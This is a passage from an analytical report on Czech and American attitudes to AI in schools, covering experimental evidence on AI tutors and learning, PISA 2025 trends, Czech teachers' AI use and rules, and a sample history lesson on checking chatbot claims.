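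### Czechs and Americans

American pollsters have asked about schools more directly. The closest match to the NMS question is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between 19 and 23 March 2026, interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen adults and asked whether, when it comes to education, AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good". Sixty-four percent said more harm, and 27% said more good.

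| Survey and subject | Positive | Negative | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMS, Czechia: quality of education | 30% | nearly half | about a fifth |
| Quinnipiac University, US: education | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| CVVM, Czechia: own life | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac University, US: day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 11% |

Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, so more Americans had to take a side. Among respondents who took one, 70% of Americans were pessimists (64 / 91), compared with about 62% of Czechs (49 / 79). That 8-point gap is larger than chance alone would usually produce, and Americans may well be more pessimistic, but differences in wording could also explain it. In another American poll, by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten adults thought AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. That is about 15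 points below Quinnipiac's figure for daily life.

Both Czechs and Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on education than about its effect on their own lives. The American evidence is better because the same people answered both questions, which were worded almost identically. Americans were also far less worried about health care than about education, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm than good there and 43% expecting more good than harm. So Czechs who expect AI to harm education are probably expressing more than a general dislike of the technology.

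Americans have become more pessimistic about AI in education as more of them have used AI tools. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, while the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. There is no reason to assume that Czechs will become more optimistic about AI's effect on schools just because more of them use chatbots.

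The American poll gives little support to the idea that millennials are naturally more optimistic. Among millennials, defined as people born from 1981 to 1996, 27% expected AI to do more good than harm in education, the same as the national figure. Among Generation Z, 29% did. The difference between the sexes was larger, with 69% of women and 59% of men expecting more harm, whereas Respekt reports no marked difference between Czech men and women.

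Americans were at least as keen as Czechs on teaching AI, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,210 adults from 9 to 13 April, found that 74% thought it very or somewhat important to teach college and university students how to use AI. Some 47% thought students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning, and 42% that they were more likely to use it to learn. If the March and April samples are both accurate, at least 38% of Americans (64 + 74 − 100) expected AI to do education more harm than good but still thought it important to teach students to use it. The equivalent minimum for Czechs is about 10%. The attitude that Plíhalová describes as Czech is therefore easier to demonstrate in the United States, though only on the question of teaching college students.

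PDK International, an American educators' association, runs a yearly poll about schools. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) describes the latest round, which surveyed a random sample of 1,005 adults from 21 to 30 June 2025. Nearly six in ten called it very important that schools educate students about technology, such as AI and the responsible use of social media, and another quarter called it somewhat important. The total of about 85% is much higher than the Czech 61%, but it may include people who only wanted lessons about social media.

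Support in the same poll depended heavily on how AI would be used. PDK International's *2025 Poll Questions* (2025) asked people whether they supported or opposed several uses of AI in education. Of those asked, 60% supported using it to tutor students, 49% supported using it to prepare lesson plans for teachers to review, and 38% supported students using it for homework. A year earlier, support had been 65% for tutoring and 62% for lesson plans (PDK International, 2025). Part of that fall may be due to a change of pollster, since Gallup had conducted the earlier polls and a university centre in Virginia took over in 2025.

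American parents appeared much less keen on AI lessons than Czech adults. In July 2026, 1,029 parents of schoolchildren chose between four positions in Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), an online survey for the technology company IBM. Seventeen per cent wanted AI literacy to be a required part of the curriculum and 23% wanted it as an optional subject, so 40% wanted schools to offer it. Another 32% thought AI could be a useful classroom tool but did not need its own class, and 28% did not think it belonged in schools at this time.

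A Czech parent who shared the view of that 32% could easily have told NMS that schools should teach pupils to work with AI, since they can learn it in history or physics. If all such parents count as supporters, the American figure rises from 40% to 72%, and the Czech 61% lies between the two. The same American parents were also more positive when the question was easier to agree with, and 65% accepted that learning about AI would help prepare students for future careers. At least a quarter of the American parents therefore saw a benefit in learning about AI but chose neither of the answers that would have put AI literacy on the timetable.

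## Whether AI makes pupils learn less or more

Experiments partly support both the pessimists and the optimists in the NMS survey. Pupils who use an ordinary chatbot for exercises can do much better on them but worse on a later test without it. Tutoring programs that hold back the answer can avoid most of this harm, and in some trials students learned more with them than without. Averages across many studies suggest that AI helps learning, but the estimated benefit may shrink a great deal once researchers account for unpublished results.

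### How better marks can go with less learning

Teachers set equations for homework so that pupils get better at solving them. Before chatbots, finished homework was fairly good evidence that a pupil had practised, although some pupils copied or had help from their parents. Now a pupil can hand in work done by a chatbot without having practised.

The practice matters because recalling something strengthens the memory more than seeing it again does. In an experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 81% of the passage, against 75% for the students who had practised recall. A week later, the rereaders recalled only 42%, against 56% for the other group. A pupil who copies a chatbot's answer may skip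 the reading as well as the recall.

Microsoft sells AI to schools, but its research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), accepts much of this. It links overdependence on chatbots to weaker memory, and warns that pupils may not develop reasoning and analysis if they skip the struggle of learning them. Some researchers call the accumulated loss "cognitive debt", according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The term suggests a lasting loss, but most of the experiments below tested only a few topics within hours or weeks, so they can't settle whether AI makes people worse at thinking in general, as many Czechs believe.

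The same software can also increase practice. A pupil who gets stuck on the third equation at home, with nobody to ask, may give up on the other seventeen. A hint, such as a suggestion to subtract 3 from both sides, lets the pupil continue while still doing most of the work. With immediate feedback, the pupil can correct a misunderstanding before repeating it in every exercise, whereas a marked notebook might come back three days later. A program can also give easier problems to one pupil and harder ones to another, which is difficult for a teacher with a full class. Even *Negative Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Mareš, 2025), an article in a Czech education journal, acknowledges that adaptive systems can fit the material to a pupil's pace.

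Which of these happens depends on what the pupil asks for and what the program is willing to give.

### The Turkish experiment

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested both mechanisms at a Turkish secondary school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils in three grades took part, and the researchers randomly chose which kind of help each class would get when practising maths.

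In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher first went over a topic, and pupils then worked on practice problems. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes. Afterwards, all pupils took an exam on the same material without computers or notes.

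| Help during practice | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no clear difference |

The percentages are relative. If pupils without AI averaged 30 points out of 100 in the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 25. Chatbots were assigned at random, so the gap can't be due to weaker pupils choosing to use one.

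*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the paper's earlier version, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". GPT-4 solved only about half of the problems correctly, and its mistakes may have added to the harm. Current models make far fewer errors in school maths, which would reduce any such harm. But a more accurate chatbot is also more tempting to copy from, so better models could make the overall effect on learning either better or worse.

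Pupils who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice marks, but then did about as well on the exam as classmates who had used a textbook. A school that judged the program by the practice marks would have thought it very successful. The exam shows only that it did no clear harm, so the website Live in the Future overstates the result when it lists the net effect on learning as positive.

Pupils who had used GPT Base made a similar mistake about themselves: they had learned less but did not think so. People's own experience of studying with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped them. Some of the NMS respondents who expected AI to improve education may have been relying on such experience, and those who expected it to make education worse could be equally wrong about the pupils they have in mind.

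Four sessions at one school are a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole education. Pupils also had little reason to use the chatbot sparingly, because the practice was part of an experiment. Over a full year, some might notice their exam marks falling and change their habits, while others might come to rely on the chatbot even more.

### Effect size, and three more experiments

Different experiments use different tests, so researchers convert the results to a common measure called the effect size. It is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. If one group of pupils averages 62 points on a test, another averages 58, and the standard deviation is 16, the effect size is (62 − 58) / 16 = 0.25. If the results follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the better group scores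 higher than about 60% of the other group, compared with 50% if the two groups had the same average. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The most favourable well-known trial comes from Harvard. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025) compared an AI tutor with good teaching in an introductory physics course, where students normally work on problems together in class while the lecturer gives feedback. In one week, half of the 194 participants studied surface tension at home with the tutor and the other half went to class. The next week, they swapped and studied fluid flow. Each student learned once in each way, so a difference in talent between the two halves could not explain the result.

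Students took a test before and after each lesson. Their scores rose more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and they typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. The tutor used the same exercises as the class. According to KQED, Kestin also gave it the feedback notes prepared for the lecture and instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin told KQED that the results were not a reason to replace professors.

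This tutor beat a lesson, while the Turkish one only matched a textbook, partly because they were used differently. In Turkey, a teacher had already explained the topic and the AI helped with practice. At Harvard, the AI gave the first explanation, and students could stop, go back or ask a question without holding anyone up. Harvard students are also unusually good at studying alone. A Czech ninth-grader sent home with the same program might close it after ten minutes. Because the test came straight after the lesson, it doesn't show how much the students remembered a month later.

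*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a World Bank trial with pupils in much less favourable conditions. In a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, first-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers supervised the sessions and suggested what to ask. The researchers chose participants at random and later tested them alongside pupils who had not taken part. The effect was 0.23 standard deviations in English and 0.31 on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

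An effect of 0.23 moves the average pupil past about 59% of the comparison group. But the comparison group had no extra English lessons, so the result combines the effects of the chatbot and six weeks of additional supervised practice. A group that met just as often with a teacher and a textbook would have separated the two. The trial shows that a supervised programme built around a chatbot can work where schools have few resources. It is weaker evidence that adding a chatbot to an ordinary Czech lesson would produce the same gain.

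Adults can also learn less when they use AI, as the Turkish pupils did. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete programming tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards without AI, that half scored 50% on average and the others 67%, an effect size of about −0.74. The half with AI finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. The gap of 17 percentage points in quiz scores is about a quarter of the other group's score, so the loss is larger than the Turkish pupils' 17%.

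Shen and Tamkin also compared quiz scores by how people had used the assistant. Those who had it write code and then asked questions to understand that code scored highest. Those who simply left the writing to it averaged about 39%, and those who relied on it for repeated debugging scored lowest, at about 24%. This fits the idea that the kind of help matters, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how to work, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The research was done at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

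A newer working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), raises the same concern about word problems in maths homework. One of the researchers, Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. FutureEd adds that the paper does not establish how many students use AI in this way or how much they lose by it.

### What happens when researchers average the studies

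A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. The first averages for AI were very high. Ruiqi Deng and colleagues, in *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?* (2025), reviewed 69 experimental studies and estimated an average effect of 0.71 on academic performance. Taken literally, this means the average student with ChatGPT does better than 76% of students without it.

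This is hard to believe given the research on human tutors. *Je dopad AI na žáky tragický?* ("Is AI's effect on pupils tragic?"; Nič, 2026), an essay in a Czech newsletter on AI, reviews that research. The last column of the table converts each effect into the share of the comparison group that the average pupil would overtake, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| What researchers measured | Effect size | Share overtaken |
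|---|---|---|
| One-to-one tutoring, Benjamin Bloom's 1984 summary of two dissertations | 2.0 | 98% |
| Human tutors, a 2011 review of 28 studies | 0.79 | 79% |
| Computer tutors, the same review | 0.76 | 78% |
| Computer tutors, 50 evaluations | 0.66 | 75% |
| Real tutoring programmes, 96 randomised experiments | 0.37 | 64% |
| AI in science and maths subjects, 49 studies, corrected for unpublished results | 0.08 | 53% |

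Estimates of tutoring's effect fell as the evidence improved. Bloom's experiments lasted three weeks, and the final tests covered exactly the probability or map-reading the children had just learned. The tutored children also got regular tests, feedback and a chance to correct their mistakes, so the tutor was only part of the treatment. In the 96 randomised experiments with actual tutoring programmes, the effect was 0.50 when teachers did the tutoring and 0.21 when volunteers did. If ChatGPT really had an effect of 0.71, it would help pupils more than tutoring by a trained teacher.

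Some of the excess may come from what the studies measure. If students can still use the chatbot in the final task, their results reflect the help they are getting as well as what they have learned. GPT Base in Turkey would have counted as a success if students had been tested while using it.

Publication bias is another likely reason. Researchers write up striking effects and journals accept them, while small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Suppose that AI's true effect is 0.1, that many teams each test it on two groups of 50 students, and that journals print only positive results that pass the usual test of statistical significance. With groups this small, a measured effect has to reach about 0.39 to pass. Only about 7% of the teams will find one that large, mostly by luck, and their published results will average 0.48, nearly five times the true effect.

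The distortion is smaller in larger studies. With 1,250 students in each group, an effect of 0.08 is large enough to be statistically significant. About 71% of the teams would publish, and their average effect would be 0.12. So if small studies report much larger effects than big ones, there is reason to suspect that some results are missing. One way to correct for this is to draw a line through the published effects, from the least precise studies to the most precise, and extend it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. Other methods estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, then give more weight to the kinds of results that often go unpublished.

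These corrections are rough. In the example above, a straight line through the two averages would end at 0.03, well below the true 0.1. The effects in small studies may also really be larger, for example because students are supervised more closely. So the 0.08 in the table is not a precise measurement, and its difference from 0.71 is not due to the correction alone, since the two meta-analyses cover different studies. But the corrected figure does show that the published literature as a whole is weak evidence for a large benefit.

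An average near zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel out. If half of the studies tested something like GPT Base and found an effect of −0.2, and the other half tested a good tutor and found +0.36, the average would be 0.08, which wouldn't help a school choose between the two programs.

### The Czech dispute over a "tragic" effect

Shortly before Nič's essay, the Czech news site Seznam Zprávy ran an article by Pavel Kasík headlined, in translation, "AI in schools helps almost miraculously. The effect on pupils' results is tragic". Nič objected to the word "tragic", saying that too little is known and people are only starting to gain experience. He acknowledged that authors do not always choose their own headlines.

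Kasík's article relied mainly on a working paper by three economists from universities in Stockholm and Hong Kong. The paper covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over thirty school months. According to Nič's summary of the estimates, pupils' homework marks rose by almost a fifth in the first six months after they started to use AI, while their results in monthly tests taken without aids fell by a fifth. The average time between opening an assignment and handing it in fell from 64 to 45 minutes. For pupils who had started at least two years before the entrance exam for upper secondary school, the estimated loss in that exam was almost a quarter. The losses were larger among boys, younger pupils and those who had been doing best.

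This repeats the Turkish pattern with far more pupils and over a much longer time. But nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so the economists compared the change in results among pupils who took it up with the change among those who did not. If users fell from 70 points to 66 while non-users rose from 70 to 71, the estimated effect would be −5 points. The method allows for users having been better or worse pupils from the start, but it fails if something else changed for them when they took up AI.

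For example, a fourteen-year-old who loses interest in school may begin to copy homework from a chatbot and also stop revising, in which case the test results would have fallen even without AI. The rise in homework marks doesn't rule this out, because a bored pupil with a chatbot can hand in excellent work. The economists' case would be stronger if future users and non-users had been progressing at a similar rate in the months before the users took up AI. The Turkish experiment found the same pattern under random assignment, so it is reasonable to think that AI caused at least part of the loss in China, though how large a part is uncertain.

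Whether the loss is "tragic" also depends on whether it is a fifth of a standard deviation or a fifth of a pupil's marks. A fall of a fifth of a standard deviation would take an average pupil from the middle of the group to a position ahead of about 42% of it. That would worry parents, particularly before an entrance exam, but most pupils would still be near where they started. A fall of a fifth in marks, say from 70 points to 56, would be much more serious. Nič's Czech wording fits either reading, but the first is more likely, since economists usually report test results in standard deviations and Nič introduces that term as one that readers of Kasík's article need.

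Nič also corrects some of what Kasík wrote about Bloom. Kasík placed Bloom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described the subjects of the experiments as doctoral students. Bloom's article places him at universities in and near Chicago, and says doctoral students conducted the experiments on children in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades. These errors don't affect the Chinese data. They matter more for the first half of the headline, because the hope of a near-miraculous AI tutor comes largely from Bloom's effect size of 2.0, which later research on tutoring has not come close to repeating.

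Nič's reply draws on 1,320 studies of AI and learning. He had language models select them by his criteria from more than twelve thousand records in scientific databases and note what each study had measured and on whom. The models opened the full text of about thirty that seemed most important, while Nič set the questions and checked disputed points. This method is good for finding out what researchers have studied but less reliable for finding out what is true, because abstracts tend to present studies at their best and publication bias affects a collection of 1,320 studies just as it affects one of 49. The Turkish experiment alone is better evidence on whether a plain chatbot can cause harm than several hundred studies without a proper comparison group.

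Kasík's article usefully drew attention to a large study with a plausible and unwelcome result. But Nič is right that a result from one Chinese county, without random assignment, cannot support a headline about pupils in general. A more accurate headline would have said that pupils who started using AI for homework did worse in tests.

### Whether harm would show in national results

Nič published his essay on 8 September 2026, the day the Czech education ministry presented the national results of PISA 2025. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and maths, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The previous round, in 2022, took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared and the 2025 round more than two years after, so comparing them is a natural way to look for the effect of chatbots on national results. Most NMS respondents had probably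 answered before the 2025 results came out, so the news can't explain much of their pessimism.

Czech pupils scored 490 points in science, against an OECD average of 482. The education ministry (MŠMT, 2026) said they were above the OECD and EU averages in all three subjects, but that results had been falling for a long time, as in almost all other member countries. The figures for changes since 2022 come from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

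| Change in points, 2022 to 2025 | Science | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | −7 | −20 | −10 |
| Slovakia | +13 | +1 | +5 |
| Poland | −4 | −7 | −5 |
| Germany | −7 | −15 | −11 |
| Estonia | +1 | −12 | −2 |
| Japan | −9 | −13 | −10 |
| OECD average | −3 | −14 | −9 |

The Czech fall in reading is large. Fifteen-year-olds typically gain about 20 points in a year of school, but the gain ranges from about 10 points in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom, so the OECD warns against converting every score difference into years of schooling. In Karlík's interview *Čtvrtina patnáctiletých v Česku nepochopí ani text návodů či smluv, říká expertka*, Veronika Laufková of Charles University said that 27% of Czech pupils did not reach the basic level in reading.

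There is some reason to suspect that AI makes pupils learn less. The OECD puts the Czech trend in reading over the decade from 2015 at −17 points, a smaller fall than in the last three years alone. Reading results must therefore have been roughly stable until 2022 and dropped only after that, when chatbots arrived. Across the OECD, reading results also fell by 20 points among pupils from better-off families, who tend to use AI more often, and by only 4 among those from poorer ones.

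But many other things happened in those three years or had begun earlier. The children who took the test in 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic closed their schools. Laufková mentioned that Czech schools now have more pupils from immigrant families, some of whom are still learning Czech. This increase can explain only part of the fall. If their share had risen by 5 percentage points and they scored 60 points lower than other pupils, the average would have dropped by 3 points.

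Pupils may also be trying less hard. Schleicher (2026) notes in *PISA 2025* that pupils don't revise for the test and that it doesn't affect their grades. In most countries, they reported making less effort in 2025 than in earlier rounds. The share of "hasty readers", who answered simple questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. A pupil who clicks through a long text out of boredom gets the same low score as one who can't understand it.

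Some of the decline came before chatbots. Reading results across the OECD peaked around 2012. Between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, pupils had growing trouble with tasks that required them to evaluate a text or combine information from several places, the kind of thinking people now fear AI will weaken. The OECD considers attention, discipline in class, absences, reading habits and time on digital devices as possible reasons for the decline in reading, and concludes that there is no single explanation. It does not name AI among the causes.

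Comparing countries doesn't point to AI as the main cause either. The OECD lists Japan and Estonia among the successful countries where pupils use AI less for schoolwork, yet reading scores fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, close to the average decline. In Slovakia, where adults use AI at least as much as Czechs do, reading scores did not fall and science scores improved. A few countries can't prove much, since each has its own reforms and problems, but Slovakia's results would be hard to explain if chatbots had caused most of the decline.

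PISA also asked pupils about their use of AI. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that pupils who never used chatbots to summarise texts, do preliminary research or draft assignments generally scored higher in science than those who did. Pupils who used AI "to help me learn" every week did about as well as non-users from similar families, while daily and occasional users did worse. The OECD cautions that these differences may reflect who uses AI and how. Pupils who read badly have more reason to ask for a summary, so poor performance may lead to chatbot use rather than result from it.

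If AI alone caused the 20-point Czech fall in reading, and harmed only the pupils who use it for schoolwork almost daily, each of them would have had to lose about 100 points (20 / 0.2). This assumes that the Czech share of such pupils is similar to the average across OECD countries, which the OECD puts at about one in five. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so this is an effect size of −1.0, about five times the likely loss in the Chinese tests. The necessary loss is much smaller if occasional users were harmed too. Only 14% of pupils never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, and spread over the other 86%, the Czech fall comes to about 23 points each. That is close to the likely Chinese loss, but pupils who rarely use AI are unlikely to lose as much as those who use it daily. If only the daily users lost 20 points each, the national average would drop by 4 points,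 a fifth of the Czech fall. Nobody could distinguish such a loss in PISA results from the effects of the pandemic, immigration or boredom, so AI may already be doing some harm that national results can neither confirm nor rule out.

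## How Czech schools use AI and teach children to work with it

Many Czech schools were already teaching pupils to work with AI a year before NMS asked whether they should. In a 2025 survey by the National Pedagogical Institute (NPI), a state body that trains teachers and advises schools, 44% of teachers used AI in lessons at least once a month, and 55% let pupils use it at least sometimes. Few schools have worked out a common approach, so what pupils learn about AI depends largely on their teachers.

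### What teachers and pupils do with AI

Between 25 August and 30 September 2025, the institute invited all 5,640 basic schools, gymnasiums and vocational secondary schools to take part. Leaders of 1,183 schools (21%) and 4,997 teachers from 838 schools responded. According to NPI ČR's *Digitální vzdělávání ve školách* (2026), the participating schools had adopted the latest digital curriculum slightly earlier than the national average. Heads who dislike technology also had little reason to spend half an hour on a questionnaire about it. The figures therefore probably overstate somewhat how keen schools are on AI.

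Even so, the share of teachers using AI has grown quickly. In 2023, 29% of teachers in basic schools and gymnasiums used it. The figure was 54% in 2024, when the institute added vocational schools, and about 83% in 2025. The Czech Statistical Office's 2025 figure for everyone aged 16 and over was only 32%. But only 32% of the teachers who used AI in 2025 used it regularly, which is about 27% of all teachers. Another 48% used it occasionally, and 20% had hardly tried it.

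Teachers use AI mainly outside lessons. Of those who use it, 80% prepare lessons with it at least once a month and 54% use it during lessons. That 54% corresponds to 44% of all teachers, the figure given at the start of this section. In lessons with AI, teachers most often show pupils how to phrase a request, how to study with a chatbot on their own, and how to generate texts and pictures. When pupils use AI themselves, they usually ask a chatbot questions and assess the answers. Two fifths of teachers let them use it to look for ideas for creative work, and vocational schools more often let them use it to solve problems.

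Younger pupils get much less of this than older ones, and the gap is growing.

| | Basic schools | Gymnasiums and vocational schools |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers who let pupils use AI at least sometimes, 2025 | 43% | 73% |
| Change since 2024, in percentage points | −4 | +8 |

Outside lessons, older pupils use AI far more than their teachers do. According to the headline of Masaryk University's *Tři čtvrtiny středoškoláků používají AI denně* (2026), three quarters of secondary students use AI daily, and some bully classmates with it. In the CVVM survey, 21% of adults used AI every day. Much of the students' use may be unrelated to school, since only about one in five 15-year-olds across the OECD used AI for schoolwork almost daily in 2025. But secondary schools that leave AI out of lessons are mostly teaching students who already use it.

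Teachers who use AI in lessons at least monthly have a much better opinion of its effects than the public. Only 7% of these teachers thought it made teaching worse, while nearly half of the NMS respondents expected it to harm the quality of education. About a quarter of the teachers thought it made teaching better, another quarter saw no difference, and more than two fifths couldn't tell.

This is weaker evidence against the pessimists than it looks. A teacher who thinks AI spoils lessons has probably stopped using it and so didn't answer. The institute's question was about teaching, whereas a parent may be worried about homework. The teachers who saw an improvement mostly mentioned more varied lessons, more engaged pupils and faster preparation. These are good things, but they don't show that pupils learned more.

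### Bans and rules

In the institute's survey, only two of the schools whose leaders had come across AI had banned it. This contradicts part of Lucie Režná's suggestion that schools put young people off AI by disapproving of it or banning it. Schools with a ban may have been less willing to answer, but even if bans were ten times as common among schools that did not respond, fewer than 2% of all schools would have one.

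Pupils encounter disapproval of AI from individual teachers rather than through a school policy. In gymnasiums and vocational schools, 27% of teachers never let pupils use AI. If a student has ten teachers who each decide independently, the chance that all ten allow it at least sometimes is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figure is higher, but most students have probably had both teachers who allow AI and teachers who never do.

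Not all of these teachers disapprove. Besides the pupils' age, their reasons included wanting pupils to think for themselves and seeing no need for AI. Others mentioned a lack of tablets, poor internet, a ban on mobile phones or their own inexperience. Some young people may also remember a phone ban as an AI ban, since a pupil with no device can't open a chatbot. In 2025, 16% of basic schools did not allow pupils' own devices in the building.

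Respondents aged 18 to 22 in the NMS survey were also mostly recalling earlier years. Those who were 21 in the summer of 2026 typically left secondary school in 2024, when teachers there were less likely to allow AI than in 2025. In 2023, most teachers had not tried it. Režná's explanation may therefore fit their schooling better than it fits schools now.

Most Czech schools lack common rules on how pupils may use AI. In 61% of schools, the leaders leave the decision to each teacher. Just under a third have school-wide rules on when pupils may use generative AI, and 8% have not dealt with the matter. Only a tenth have a worked-out strategy, with 17% of gymnasiums, 14% of vocational schools and 7% of basic schools having one. *AI ve výuce není podvádění, říkají odborníci. Školy však potřebují jasná pravidla* (Keményová, 2026) still described schools this way in August 2026, but it used the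 same 2025 figures, so some schools may have written rules since.

Leaving the decision to teachers has advantages. A language teacher has more reason than a physics teacher to forbid a translation program, and teachers told the institute that they want to choose whether and how to use AI. But pupils may then face different rules in different subjects. A pupil who asks a chatbot for an essay outline in history, with the teacher's approval, may be accused of cheating for doing the same in Czech. A school could avoid most of these problems by setting common rules, such as which programs pupils may use, what they must never type into them and how they declare their use, and letting teachers decide how AI may be used in each assignment.

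Rules are vaguest for homework, which pupils do without a teacher watching. About a tenth of teachers don't address the use of AI in class, but a quarter of those who set homework don't address its use in homework. When the institute asked what keeps teachers from using AI in lessons more often or more effectively, 40% named uncertainty about how to assess work made with it, 18% named lack of time, and 16% worried that using it was a kind of cheating.

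The choice of program also affects how pupils' personal data is handled. The institute recommends that schools use AI under a school licence, within the Microsoft or Google systems they already have. However, 86% of schools rely on free access, and only 9% have bought licences for their teachers. Some free versions come with a school account, so some of the schools relying on free access may still be following the advice. But a teacher who pastes an essay with a pupil's name on it into a private account sends that pupil's data to a company with which the school has no contract.

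### What pupils would learn

NMS did not define "working with AI", but educators have begun to. In 2026, the European Commission and the OECD presented a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. AI literacy means knowing how AI works, how to use it, how to check its answers and when not to rely on it. The framework has four domains: engage with AI, create with AI, manage AI and shape AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*, it includes 19 competences that combine knowledge, skills and attitudes. Assessing a chatbot's answer belongs to the first domain, and deciding whether to use a chatbot for a task belongs to the third.

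The Czech institute has had a working group on AI since spring 2023 that writes recommendations for heads, teachers, pupils and parents. According to Keményová's summary of them, teachers should learn to use AI themselves and then teach pupils to ask questions, look for mistakes, verify sources, think critically and take responsibility for whatever they produce with AI.

Pupils can understand the last four of these much better if they know how a chatbot produces an answer. The language model inside it splits text into short pieces and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. After "The Velvet Revolution began on 17 November", it might give "1989" 97%, "1939" 1% and everything else 2%. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. "1939" gets some probability because many texts also mention 17 November 1939, when the Nazis closed the Czech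 universities. Developers train models further to give useful and accurate answers, and many chatbots can search the web, but a chatbot can still write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

A class can try next-word prediction without a computer. The teacher reads out "Once upon a time there was a…" and each of 25 pupils writes the next word on a slip of paper. If 14 write "king", 6 "prince", 3 "miller" and 2 "dragon", the class has given "king" a probability of 56%. The teacher then draws one slip from a hat, adds the word to the story and asks for the next. The result usually sounds like a fairy tale, even though nobody planned it and the events never happened. Ten-year-olds can follow this exercise, and it explains why a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question.

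The next skill is asking. Pupils soon find that a chatbot gives better answers when they state the task, the reader and the length, or paste in the text they are working from. The kind of help they ask for matters more for learning. A pupil who types "3x + 7 = 22" will probably get the solution, while one who writes "I'm stuck on 3x + 7 = 22, give me one hint and not the answer" will probably get only the hint. Asking for hints makes an ordinary chatbot more like GPT Tutor, the program that did no clear harm in the Turkish experiment. But a pupil using an ordinary chatbot can ask for the full answer at any moment, and many will when homework is due the next day.

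Pupils need to check answers even from a very accurate chatbot. If an answer contains ten factual claims and each is correct with a probability of 98%, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. In a class of 25, four or five pupils would get an answer with at least one mistake. The other twenty would check everything and find no mistakes, which could easily teach them that checking is a waste of time. So pupils also need to learn to start with names, dates, numbers, quotations and any claim on which the rest of the argument depends.

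Sometimes it is better not to use AI. A pupil practising fractions gains nothing if a program does them. It is also unwise to ask AI about something one cannot check, or to type in a friend's secrets.

Finally, pupils declare how they used AI and what they did themselves. A teacher who reads "I asked Copilot for a list of events, checked the dates in the textbook and wrote the text myself" knows what to give credit for. This works only if honest pupils don't get worse marks than those who keep quiet, which again requires clear rules.

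### A lesson on 17 November 1989

A ninth-grade history teacher could teach a class to check AI answers in a single lesson on the day the Velvet Revolution began, which Czech pupils know as a public holiday.

The pupils first spend five minutes writing down what they already know, without devices. This gives them some practice in recall and notes to compare with a chatbot's text. The teacher then hands out the chatbot's short account of the day, and the class underlines every statement that could be true or false. Suppose they find these five statements.

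| Claim in the chatbot's text | Result of checking |
|---|---|
| Students marched to mark 50 years since the Nazis closed the Czech universities | Correct |
| The march began at Albertov, in Prague | Correct |
| Police stopped the march on Národní Street and beat people | Correct |
| A student called Martin Šmíd died of his injuries | False |
| The Communist Party leadership resigned the next day | False: it resigned on 24 November |

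Each group takes one claim and has to find two independent sources. Another chatbot doesn't count, because its developers probably trained it on much of the same text, so it may repeat the same mistake. Two websites that copied the same encyclopedia entry count as one source.

The group checking the resignation will finish quickly, since any timeline of the revolution gives the date. The group checking the story of Martin Šmíd will have a harder time. The report of a dead student spread that weekend, and Radio Free Europe broadcast it, so pupils may find a genuine source from November 1989 that supports the chatbot's answer. According to later histories, the report was false and nobody died. The teacher can then ask which source to believe. The broadcast is closer to the event, but the broadcasters were relying on somebody's word during a crisis. Later writers knew that students of that name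 had turned up alive.

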